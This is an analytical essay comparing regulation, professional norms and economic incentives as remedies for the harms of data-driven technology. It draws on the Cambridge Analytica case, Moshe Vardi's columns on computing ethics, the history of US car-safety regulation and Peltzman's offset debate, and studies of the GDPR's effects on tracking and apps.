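# Regulation, professional norms or economic incentives: which best addresses the harms of technology

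## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Data-driven systems, including AI systems, are programs that collect or learn from data about people and use it to rank, target, predict or decide. They help to choose who gets a loan, which posts appear in a feed and which voters a campaign contacts. Many people think some of what these systems do is wrong, but they disagree about how to address it. One camp wants laws enforced by officials. Another relies on the ethics of the engineers and firms that build the systems. A third expects both approaches to fail as long as the harm is profitable, and wants to change the economic incentives.

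### The Cambridge Analytica case

In 2014 Cambridge Analytica, a firm that sold voter profiles to American political campaigns, partnered with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge. Researchers at the university had found that a person's Facebook "likes" predict personality traits, and Kogan already had a Facebook app he could adapt for this purpose. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Commissioner Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, describes the method. A survey company paid Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook profiles. Kogan used the answers and likes to train an algorithm to score personality from likes alone. The app also collected the likes of participants' Facebook friends, who had never used it, and the algorithm scored them too. Cambridge Analytica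 then matched the scores to voter records. Some 250,000 to 270,000 people took the survey, and the app collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends.

The offence that the FTC found in this harvest was narrower than the scandal. Half the participants at first refused to share their profiles, so the survey began to promise that it would not download names or "any other identifiable information". It collected their Facebook User IDs anyway. That promise was the deception. Taking the friends' data was something Facebook's own developer tools allowed. (Cambridge Analytica never answered the complaint, so the commission took its staff's allegations as fact.)

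Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined the firm's servers. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) repeated Facebook's estimate that up to 87 million people were affected worldwide. But it also found that the firm had bought most of its data from commercial brokers and processed it with free, widely used software, and that the firm's own staff doubted the predictions. The ICO could not establish whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

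What would each remedy have done about this?

Britain and the United States both had rules that applied to Facebook before the Cambridge Analytica harvest, but those rules did not prevent it. In Britain, the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old statute permitted and about six minutes of the company's revenue at its 2018 rate. Meyer (2018) explained in *Facebook Is Getting Its First Big Fine Over the Cambridge Analytica Scandal* that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which came in after the harvesting, allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. For Facebook, the maximum would have been around $2.2 billion. In the United States, Facebook was under a 2012 order not to mislead users about how it shared their information. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken the order, and settled for $5 billion, about 9% of a year's revenue. A ban on collecting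 friends' data could still have made a large difference. Friends made up more than 99% of the people in the American data, so if Facebook had obeyed such a ban, Cambridge Analytica would have had roughly a quarter of a million profiles.

Several people could also have refused. Kogan ran the project through a company he had set up separately from his university post. In May 2014 Facebook rejected his request to keep collecting data after May 2015, saying it would breach the platform's terms, but left his app running for the remaining year. Some people at Cambridge Analytica had doubts, but the ones the ICO describes were about whether the predictions worked and whether the bosses were overselling them. A stronger norm against taking strangers' data might have stopped Kogan, but it would also have had to stop other developers who had old apps and wanted the money.

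The project cost Cambridge Analytica a little over $500,000, or about a cent per profile. A charge of a dollar per profile would have pushed the bill past $50 million and probably ended the project. But the charge would have had to come early, because Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018, and a bankrupt firm is usually judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay in full the damages a court awards. Facebook could pay, but its directors largely did not have to. Shareholders who sued them over the affair originally sought at least $7 billion and settled for $190 million, which insurers paid, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

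### The surveillance business model

A company with a surveillance business model makes money by collecting personal data and using it to sell targeted advertising. Facebook charges its users nothing but records what they do, and according to the FTC, advertising targeted with this data brought in most of its $55.8 billion of revenue in 2018. Anything more Facebook learns about a person can sharpen the targeting, and it pays that person nothing for the information. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. The cost to the friends whose data Cambridge Analytica obtained is close to a textbook case, because the participants got a few dollars and Cambridge Analytica got its profiles, while the friends were not party to the deal.

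Years before Facebook existed, Lessig (1999) explained in *The Law of the Horse* why so much of this was legal. Americans had no property right in information about themselves, so it was "free for the taking", and they could not see it being taken. A shopper would notice an employee following them round a store with a stopwatch, and could leave. A website can do the same without people knowing, so they have no chance to refuse. Systems that collected data by default were therefore cheap for the collector and consistent with the law. This legality is central to the computer scientist Moshe Vardi's case for regulation in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing*, which calls the model "completely legal in many countries".

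The law on gathering and sharing personal data varies by country, and judges have disagreed about how it applies. The FTC's main charges against both Cambridge Analytica and Facebook were about deception, so an American firm that had gathered the same data and told the truth about it would have been much harder to pursue. Canadian law requires meaningful consent. In 2023 a federal judge ruled that the country's privacy commissioner had not shown that Facebook failed to get it, but the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and found a breach. Facebook appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case in March 2026 and reserved judgment, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public-interest law clinic. Only 272 Canadians had installed the app, but Facebook estimates that it may have exposed the data of more than 600,000.

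### Harm, and the gap between unethical and illegal

To harm people is to set back something they have a stake in, such as their money, health, reputation, chance at a job, or control over who knows what about them. This definition is hard to apply to data-driven systems. Most of the friends whose likes Kogan copied probably lost nothing measurable in money. When the British fine was settled, the ICO (2019) spoke of a "serious risk of harm" to citizens' data, which is a weaker claim than harm. Any damage to an election would affect everyone, without identifiable individual victims. The Cambridge Analytica affair involved very little harm if only proven loss counts, but tens of millions of instances if losing control of one's own data counts too. Many disputes about remedies are really disputes about what counts as harm, since a remedy that looks excessive under the narrower definition can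 look feeble under the broader one.

Whether conduct is unethical is also a separate question from whether it is illegal. In the United States that Lessig described in 1999, an online shop could log every item a customer lingered over without telling anyone. Many people would call that wrong, but it was generally lawful. A driver who does 60 on an empty highway with a limit of 55, to get an injured passenger to hospital, breaks the law, but most people would not blame the driver. The distinction affects which remedies are available. If the complaint is that a firm broke the law, the answer may be better enforcement. If the firm's conduct was wrong but lawful, a regulator has nothing to enforce, and someone has to write a new rule, shame the firm or make the conduct expensive.

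### The three remedies, and where they overlap

*Regulation* means legal rules that set in advance what a firm must or must not do, and that a public authority enforces. The GDPR is an example.

A *professional norm* is a standard of conduct to which members of an occupation hold one another, whether or not it appears in a written code. *Self-regulation* is a related institutional arrangement in which a profession, an industry or a firm makes rules and enforces them on itself. Facebook's terms for app developers were an example of self-regulation.

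An *economic incentive* is anything that changes the profit or loss from an action. Taxes and insurance premiums qualify, as do customers who leave.

The three categories overlap. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, is law because a court imposes it, but it also works as an economic incentive because the size of the payment deters other firms. Some of the dispute over which remedy works best is about which category liability belongs to. Licensing combines professional norms with law. A medical licence typically rests on standards that doctors played a large part in writing, and the state bars anyone who loses the licence from practising. Software has little that resembles this, although Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, did receive a seven-year ban from serving as a company director in Britain.

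The 2019 settlement between Facebook and the FTC combines all three approaches. The $5 billion penalty is an economic incentive. The accompanying order is regulation, since it requires Mark Zuckerberg to personally certify compliance every quarter and exposes him to civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. The order also covers part of Facebook's self-regulation. The FTC had alleged that Facebook enforced its rules for developers inconsistently, often depending on whether a developer was making it money. Facebook must now cut off developers who fail to certify that they follow its rules. It still writes those rules, but it faces legal risk if it ignores violations.

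### Lessig's four constraints

Lessig's account of four constraints that act together on behaviour explains much of the overlap between regulation, norms and incentives. Law constrains people through the threat of punishment, social norms through the threat of a community's disapproval, and markets through price. The fourth constraint is architecture, meaning how the physical world or a piece of software is built. A brick wall blocks snooping, and a login page keeps out anyone without the password. Prices and architecture constrain people at the moment they act, while legal punishment and disapproval come afterwards, though people who have absorbed a norm may restrain themselves beforehand.

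Lawmakers can also act indirectly, through the market, norms or architecture. In Lessig's example, a government that wants to reduce smoking can use law directly by banning cigarettes in certain places. It can also tax cigarettes (the market), pay for advertisements that make smoking look foolish (norms), or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine (architecture). The same four approaches apply to friends' data on Facebook. A legislature could have banned its collection, charged for each profile, paid for a campaign to warn users, or required that the developer tools not provide the data.

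Facebook chose the last of these for itself. In April 2014 it announced a new version of its tools that would return data only on an app's own users. Existing apps could keep using the old version for a year, which made Kogan's old app so attractive, and the FTC alleges that some apps kept getting friends' data until at least June 2018. Where the change did apply, protecting friends' data no longer depended on a developer's honesty, because the tools didn't return that data.

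To protect privacy in general, Lessig wanted the law to give people a property right in their data. Websites would then have to ask for the data, which would give them a reason to adopt software that negotiates consent automatically. Lessig doubted that such software would spread otherwise, since no site will pay for data it can get free.

Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, argued that Lessig was wrong to classify software as architecture because it is a separate kind of constraint. A program acts automatically and immediately, as a wall does, but it can enforce almost any rule a programmer can describe, the people it constrains may be unable to see where the limits are, and it can fail suddenly. This matters for Facebook's fix, because a company that closes off friends' data in one version of its tools can open it again in another. Hetcher (2000), in *Climbing the Walls of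 Your Electronic Cage*, objected instead that Lessig overstated the importance of code. American copyright law changed the internet considerably by shielding service providers from some lawsuits, without any clever engineering.

Neither objection makes architecture a fourth remedy on the same level as regulation, professional norms and economic incentives. Somebody has to decide to build the safer system, and they will do it because a law requires it, because the engineers insist, or because it is profitable.

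### What "best" could mean

Lessig would choose by weighing benefits against drawbacks, and expects the right mix to vary with the setting. Norms may work well in a small, close community, but law or the market may have to replace them as ties between members weaken. This approach doesn't specify what counts as a benefit, and people who argue about the best remedy often have different benefits in mind.

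The obvious meaning of "best" is that an approach reduces harm the most. This standard favours approaches that act early, because data is hard to retrieve once it has been copied. The ICO found what appeared to be the project's data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, years after Facebook had demanded its deletion.

Fair compensation is a separate goal, and a remedy can serve one goal well and the other badly. The British fine went to the Treasury, so the people whose data Facebook had exposed got none of it. In the United States, a $725 million class settlement paid users $29.42 on average, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. AARP's *Second Batch of Facebook User Privacy Settlement Payments Have Begun* reports that the smallest first payment was $4.89 and that, of more than 240 million eligible users, only those who filed a claim got anything.

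Enforcement can also be laborious and slow. To work out what one mid-sized consultancy had done, the ICO had to handle 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents. Kogan's surveys ran in the summer of 2014, but Facebook didn't pay the British fine until November 2019. American users began to receive money in 2025, and Canada's Supreme Court was hearing arguments in 2026.

Democratic legitimacy is the criterion that engineers and economists are most likely to leave out. Voters can remove a legislature that writes a bad privacy law, but they had no say when Facebook gave app developers access to data about users' friends, or when it later ended that access, as most critics wanted. Lessig worried that privately written code could override values the public had settled by law. The change to the developer tools was faster and cheaper than anything a regulator did in the case, but a person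 who puts legitimacy first could accept that and still prefer a statute.

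## The argument that law is the remedy for harmful but legal business

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in 2018, universities hurried to start courses on computing ethics, and the press wondered whether technology companies needed chief ethics officers. Moshe Vardi, who taught such a course at Rice University, doubted that a lack of ethics was the problem. In January 2019, he argued in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, that the remedy was law.

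### Vardi's 2019 argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The surveillance business model leads to harms such as the Cambridge Analytica affair.
2. This business is enormously profitable and, in many countries, legal.
3. Companies will not give up a profitable, legal business because of ethical qualms.
4. The law can restrict the business or forbid it.

Vardi concludes that a society offended by the surveillance business model should change its laws, and that computing has a "public policy crisis" rather than an ethics crisis.

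Vardi sees a "direct line" from the business model to Cambridge Analytica, but the deception the FTC pursued was already illegal, and better enforcement might have dealt with it. The collection of friends' data, which Facebook allowed, is the part that fits Vardi's description.

Much of what these companies do is legal, but Vardi also says that the industry has lobbied successfully against regulation for decades. If so, the companies helped to make their business legal, and they can't cite the law as though they had no influence on it. Criticising them for the lobbying is an ethical complaint, and the argument doesn't rebut it.

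Companies do sometimes give up legal profits. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, stopped selling cigarettes in 2014 and expected to lose about $2 billion a year in revenue. But that was a small fraction of its sales, selling cigarettes conflicted with its plans to become a health-care company, and smokers could still buy them elsewhere. Facebook would have had to give up the source of most of its revenue. Vardi's premise is therefore too strong as a universal rule, but it's a good guide to how companies treat their main source of revenue. If one company does give up a harmful business, a less scrupulous competitor can take its customers.

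Vardi uses the ban on selling human organs to show that law can forbid a profitable trade. Americans banned the trade because they find it repugnant, and the ban works through law enforcement rather than continuing debate about ethics. That is a fair account of enforcement, but it also means that the ban exists because enough people cared about the ethics. Vardi accepts this, and in a longer version of the argument for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, he quotes Chief Justice Earl Warren's remark that "law floats in a sea of ethics".

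The weak step is the conclusion that the crisis is one of policy and not of ethics. The four premises support a claim about which remedy will work, but someone could accept them all and still think that the people running these companies are behaving badly.

The longer version is also milder. In it, Vardi calls for regulation alongside ethics education and market competition, and proposes starting with rules that most people would accept: software licences in plain language, prompt disclosure of data breaches, and independent audits of automated systems that help judges make decisions. These might be good rules, but a company could comply with them all and still collect personal data to sell advertising. Vardi offers them as a first step towards harder questions, such as how large technology companies should be.

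Companies often object that regulation stifles innovation. Vardi replies that it is supposed to, since a ban is meant to discourage the kinds of innovation the public doesn't want. He concedes that a clumsy rule can also discourage other kinds, but says that car regulation encouraged inventions in safety and fuel efficiency.

### What made driving safer

Cars are Vardi's main evidence that law works. Car crashes now kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but the risk per mile has fallen for most of the time since the Ford Model T went into production in 1908. Vardi credits safer cars, safer roads, driver licensing and drink-driving laws, and points out that the improvement didn't come from training drivers in ethics.

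The comparison is slightly off, because drivers correspond to the users of software, while the people whom universities were rushing to teach ethics correspond to the engineers who design cars. The history of driving tests is therefore weak evidence about whether ethics training would have changed what car engineers did.

The American record itself is long and detailed. These figures come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table compiled by the Federal Highway Administration:

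| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 751 | 40.59 |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1946 | 31,874 | 9.35 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1986 | 46,087 | 2.51 |
| 2006 | 42,708 | 1.42 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Congress first gave the federal government broad power over car design in 1966. The death rate fell by 86% over the 58 years from 1908 to 1966 and by 78% over the next 58 years, to 2024. Federal vehicle standards therefore can't explain the earlier decline. Other public policy may explain some of it, since governments were building roads and licensing drivers in those decades, but we can't tell how much from the death rate alone.

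The years around 1966 are better evidence for regulation. The rate, which had been falling, rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. In 1965 the campaigner Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of selling dangerous designs, and the uproar helped bring about the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the next year. According to the economics website Econlib, in the mid to late 1960s the government made seat belts mandatory for all occupants, along with energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. By 1976 the rate had fallen to 3.25, though not all of the decline was due to vehicle standards. Deaths fell by about 9,000 in 1974 alone, when fuel was short and Congress had just imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

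The most detailed estimate of what vehicle technology achieved comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) combined the agency's evaluations of individual safety devices with crash records from 1968 to 2019. They estimate that the devices saved more than 860,000 lives. They put the cost at about $1 trillion and the benefits at $17.3 trillion, most of which is the value they place on quality of life. The benefits are $3.7 trillion if they count only economic losses, such as medical bills and lost work.

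NHTSA was evaluating its own standards, and its publicity overstated the result. Its *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing all 860,000 deaths. Simons and colleagues credit the standards with preventing 552,174 of them, or 64%, and attribute the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily.

Those roughly 310,000 other lives complicate the idea that companies act only when the law forces them to, but they don't show that carmakers sacrificed profit. Airbags sold several years before the government required them because some buyers were willing to pay for protection.

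Safer vehicles also leave much of the improvement unexplained. NHTSA estimates that the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than one from the late 1950s. By a rough calculation, that alone would have cut the 1959 death rate of 5.17 to about 2.3. The actual rate in 2012 was 1.14, so other factors halved it again. Roads, drink-driving laws, licensing and emergency medicine are the obvious candidates. Vardi lists the first three but gives no figures for their contributions, and the effects of each can't be separated using national death rates.

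International figures also suggest that vehicle rules are only part of the answer. According to Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety website, annual road deaths fell by 16.2% in the United States over the 23 years to 2002, but by 46.0% in Britain, 49.9% in Canada and 51.1% in Australia. Canadians drive much the same cars as Americans, so car design is unlikely to account for a gap that wide. These are total deaths, however, and Americans nearly doubled the distance they drove over the period, so their death rate per mile fell by 55%.

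Seat belts show how much a law can depend on the people it is meant to protect. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1983 fewer than 15% of people wore them. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear belts, and most other states followed. By 2007 more than 80% of people wore them. Simons and colleagues estimate that safety equipment saved 4,275 lives in 1983 and 10,042 in 1987, and they attribute much of the growth from the mid-1980s to belt use. The equipment rule did not do much good until millions of drivers formed the habit of wearing belts. Laws requiring belt use probably helped, along with publicity campaigns whose cost Simons and colleagues did not estimate.

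### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had not reduced highway deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the mandatory devices, but Peltzman thought they ignored how drivers respond to a safer car. A driver who is less likely to die in a crash has less reason to be careful, and may drive faster or follow more closely. Using national data over time, he found signs that regulation had saved some vehicle occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, and he estimated that the offset was virtually complete.

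Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, give a simple model of the idea. Suppose that an airbag changes the chance of an injury accident by β₁ if the driver's speed stays the same. It also leads the driver to go faster by β₃, and each unit of extra speed raises the chance of an injury accident by β₂. The net effect of the airbag is then

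β₁ + β₂β₃.

An airbag directly reduces the risk of injury, but it also raises that risk indirectly if drivers respond by speeding up. Engineers measure only the direct effect. If the two effects cancel out, the driver gets a faster journey and no extra safety. If the indirect effect is larger, the airbag makes injuries more likely. Theory can't determine which will happen, so answering the question requires data.

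The evidence is mixed on how much riskier driving offsets the benefits of safety regulation. Critics objected that Peltzman's fatality rates did not separate cars from motorcycles, and that regulation did appear to reduce deaths once the model allowed for this. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the protective effect of the devices appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found an offset large enough to matter, although their estimates were imprecise.

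In all of these studies, the results could be skewed by who buys safer cars. If careful people are the first to buy cars with airbags, airbags will look effective even if they do nothing. Winston and colleagues tried to correct for this by following 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, 271 of whom switched to a car with an airbag. Careful drivers were more likely to have airbags and antilock brakes. After allowing for that, the researchers found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers were trading the extra safety for faster trips.

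That conclusion goes further than the data. The study had no data on driving speed. Its original sample contained 646 accidents, but only 16 caused an evident injury or worse, and airbags matter most in those accidents. Engineers initially estimated that airbags would cut the chance of injury by 20%. A study with 16 such cases could easily miss an effect of that size, so failing to find one is weak evidence that drivers had cancelled it out.

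In Chicago Booth's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his original study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to do it again. He still believes that people respond to safety rules, and says the continuing debate is about how large the response is in particular cases. The evidence fits that more modest position. Some drivers probably do take more risks in safer cars, but the case that they cancel out the whole benefit is weak. Estimates like those of Simons and colleagues may still be somewhat too high, because evaluations of how well a device protects people in a crash can miss crashes that the device encouraged.

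### How cars differ from software

Researchers could argue about Peltzman's claim for decades because they agreed on what to count. NHTSA keeps a census of every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days, and it can estimate deaths by month and by state. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts last year's total at 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. With this data, researchers have a chance of detecting when a standard fails.

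No such census exists for the harms of data-driven systems, and the ICO couldn't even trace Kogan's data to a particular part of a campaign. A legislature that banned the collection of friends' data could count how many companies complied, but would struggle to show how much harm the ban had prevented, or whether companies had found another way to do the same harm. Regulation may still be the right remedy, but this difficulty makes it harder to detect a bad rule or defend a good one.

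Cars also change slowly. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was in 12.5% of passenger cars in 2004, and the government required it in all new ones from the 2012 model year. During those eight years, regulators could study a device whose job stayed the same. Old cars stay on the road for years, which delays the benefits of a new standard but gives everyone time to see how it performs. A software company can change its product for all its users at once. That could let a good rule take effect much faster than any car standard, but it also lets the company redesign the product to avoid a rule that describes the old version too closely.

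Car buyers are usually among the people their cars might kill, so carmakers can sell them safety. This helps explain the voluntary equipment. The market does less for people outside the car. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) links an increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of SUVs, whose buyers don't bear that risk. Like those pedestrians, the Facebook friends whose likes Kogan copied were exposed to risk by other people's choices. For harms of this kind, the case for law is stronger than the car comparison suggests, because companies are less likely to make the sort of voluntary improvements that saved so many drivers.

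### What Vardi withdrew in 2024

Vardi was already giving ethics a larger role by 2022. In *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, he still described surveillance capitalism as legal and enormously profitable, but now compared it with the ACM's code of ethics, which asks computing professionals to support the public good consistently. He thought it would be extremely hard to argue that the business model does so. The ACM had begun to require award nominators to attest that, to the best of their knowledge, their candidate had not violated the code. Vardi asked how this should apply to people who run technology companies, and noted that Google was funding the $1 million prize for the ACM's highest honour, the Turing Award. One ACM conference had been stricter, suspending its sponsorship relationship with Google after the company parted with two leaders of its AI ethics team.

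In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (late 2024), Vardi withdrew the 2019 column's denial that computing had an ethics crisis, but wrote that he had been "right to advocate for laws and regulation". He did not withdraw the claim that companies can't be expected to give up profitable, legal business, and he added that the belief that free markets always serve the public good "has no theoretical basis".

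Vardi gives two reasons for the change. He had become much more worried about the harm computing does, including political polarisation and the power of large technology companies. He had also come to think that employees of those companies mostly avoid asking whether they should work there. He answers "It depends" to the question of whether it is ethical to work for them, and his main example is Uber under its former chief executive Travis Kalanick. Quoting *Wired*, he says the company skirted regulations and shrugged off safety problems. He says many employees knew and stayed, and the public saw the internal files only in 2022, when a whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 of them.

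The evidence for a crisis is thin. Vardi offers no survey of what technology workers think about their jobs, and says only that he believes most of them aren't asking hard questions. The Uber example also fits awkwardly with the 2019 argument, which was about businesses that do harm within the law, because Uber was accused partly of evading existing rules. At most, the example shows about remedies that enforcing rules can depend on employees who are willing to report what their company is doing.

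Both columns call for law, but they contradict each other about whether there is an ethics crisis, as Vardi openly says. He could withdraw his 2019 claim about the crisis without changing his premises, because it never followed from them. Those premises concern companies, whereas the 2024 complaint concerns the individuals who work for them, and ethical appeals may influence a company's engineers even if they can't influence the company.

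There is still some tension between the columns over what those engineers' ethics could accomplish. If enough engineers refused to build harmful products, the products would become more expensive to make, and the refusals would achieve some of what Vardi said in 2019 only law could do. If the refusals changed nothing, the engineers might avoid personal complicity, but the harm would continue until someone passed a law. Vardi tells workers to ask the question but does not say which outcome he expects.

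## What data-protection and algorithm laws have changed in practice

Vardi's case for regulation depends on companies obeying rules that cost them money. Many obey without calculating whether a violation would be profitable, because their managers respect the law or fear bad publicity. A company that does make the calculation will compare what it gains by breaking a rule with what it expects to pay.

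### When a fine is large enough to deter

Suppose that a company gains G by breaking a rule, that it has a chance p of paying a penalty, and that the penalty is F. Breaking the rule loses money on average only if

G < p × F.

If the breach brings in $200 million and the chance of a penalty is 10%, the fine has to exceed $2 billion for the breach to lose money on average. A fine of $1 billion would be five times the gain, but the company would still come out $100 million ahead on average. If the company pays five years after it collects the gain, and earns 10% a year on the money in the meantime, the fine has to exceed about $3.2 billion.

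Better enforcement can substitute for bigger fines, which matters because legislatures usually cap fines. If a company would gain $200 million from a breach and has a 50% chance of paying a penalty, any fine over $400 million would deter it. Under the GDPR's 4% cap, a company with revenue of $10 billion risks at most $400 million. If it has only a 10% chance of paying, its expected loss can't exceed $40 million, so the same breach would be profitable on average.

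The test is crude because it ignores legal fees, lost customers and court orders that restrict the business, and because nobody inside a company knows p precisely. Managers may also fear a small personal penalty more than a large one that shareholders pay.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The FTC's 2019 penalty equalled 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its 2018 profit. The FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, cited both percentages when he defended the settlement, according to NextTV's *FTC's Simons*. Whether the penalty was big enough to deter depends on what Facebook gained from the breach, rather than on its share of revenue or profit. An expected 10% chance of a $5 billion penalty would have deterred Facebook only from breaches worth less than $500 million.

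The FTC published no estimate of Facebook's gain. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) complained that the commissioners who backed the settlement cited no analysis of that gain, and argued that Facebook's potential liability was probably far more than $5 billion. When Google broke an FTC order in 2012, the commission obtained a penalty of more than five times the company's unjust gains. Even a penalty of five times the gain deters a company only if it expects a more than 20% chance of having to pay.

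*Facebook's $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High*, from the free-market think tank CEI, took the opposite view. It accepted only for the sake of argument that the FTC could make Facebook hand over its gains. The Supreme Court bore out that doubt in 2021, when it ruled that the provision Chopra had cited for recovering such gains did not let the FTC collect money. Simons defended the settlement on practical grounds, arguing that the alternative was years of litigation that would probably achieve far less.

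The FTC could seek a civil penalty only because Facebook was already under an order. The maximum penalty for breaking an order was then $42,530 per violation, so about 118,000 violations would have supported a $5 billion penalty. For a first privacy offence, the FTC usually can't impose a fine unless a specific statute allows it. In the deterrence condition, F is then zero, so raising p doesn't help. On the day of the settlement, Polonetsky argued in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* (2019) that Congress should strengthen the agency's power to impose penalties.

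The FTC also hoped to change Facebook's conduct through its new order, which lasts 20 years. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it, and an outside assessor must gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what management says. The assessor's independence was contentious because PricewaterhouseCoopers had been assessing Facebook's privacy programme under the earlier order when the violations occurred. Chopra objected that the new order still let Facebook decide how much data to collect, provided it documented its decisions, and that it gave the company's officers and directors immunity. The commission approved the settlement by three votes to two.

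Investors seemed untroubled. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Facebook's shares closed that day at $204.66, up more than 50% since the start of the year. That is weak evidence about deterrence, because investors had expected a large penalty for months and the share price also reflects everything else about the business. A better sign of trouble is the FTC's 2023 allegation that the company had not fully complied with the new order either, which the company rejected.

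### What the GDPR did to tracking

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, often consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights such as seeing and deleting the data companies hold about them. It covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based. This broad reach helps enforcement but makes the law's effects harder to study, because researchers struggle to find similar companies that it doesn't cover.

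*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. These vendors supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many collect data on the site's visitors. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began in May 2018, websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. The overall fall had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer among advertising vendors.

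The same study found that websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. The vendor market became about 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Websites that have to justify every vendor they use may prefer to keep the well-known ones. If so, a law partly aimed at the surveillance business model strengthened the two biggest companies that use it, at least for a while.

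Counting vendors reveals little about how much data they collect, and direct measures of data are also hard to interpret. In *Balancing Act*, Goldberg illustrates this with records from Adobe Analytics, a service that counts visits and sales for websites. Recorded visits may fall because fewer people come to the site, which is an economic loss, or because more visitors refuse to let Adobe record them, which the GDPR was meant to make possible. Goldberg and two colleagues found that recorded page views and recorded revenue from EU users both fell by about 12%, and concluded that both causes contributed. Treating the whole 12% as lost business therefore overstates the law's economic harm and overlooks some of its benefit.

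Refusing to be tracked can also help the trackers a little. Aridor, Che and Salz, in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, used data from a company that served online travel sites. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5%, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. The likely reason is that some people had previously protected themselves by deleting cookies, the small files that identify a browser, and each deletion made the same person look like a new visitor. Once those people could refuse outright, they no longer appeared in the data as several different visitors, and the consumers who stayed became more valuable to advertisers.

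Many websites did not offer a fair choice about consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners on popular British websites that used one of the five leading banner suppliers. It checked whether each site asked for an explicit action, made refusing as easy as accepting, and left the boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the banners met all three conditions. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the refusal button off the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points. A website that breaks the rule in this way gets much more data, and to catch it a regulator has to find one banner among millions.

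### What the GDPR did to apps

The largest estimated harm from the GDPR is in the app market. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%.

Their reasoning treats leaving and entering differently. The developer of an existing app knows what it earns, so the apps that leave are mostly ones with few users. The developer of a new app has to guess. Write the app's true revenue as ρ and the developer's estimate as

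r = ρ + ε,

where ε is an error. Before the GDPR, the developer launches if r is greater than the development cost C₀. Afterwards the cost rises to C₁, revenue falls by Δ, and the developer launches only if r − Δ is greater than C₁. If developers guess well, the apps that disappear at this stage are duds. If they guess badly, the law also stops some apps that would have been hits.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

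Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), objected that the study had no control condition and lacked a key variable, so it probably overestimated how many apps left the Play Store because of the GDPR. Other changes in the store at the time might explain the exits better. Janßen and colleagues could partly answer this objection, because the entry of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't run. They had no such comparison for exits.

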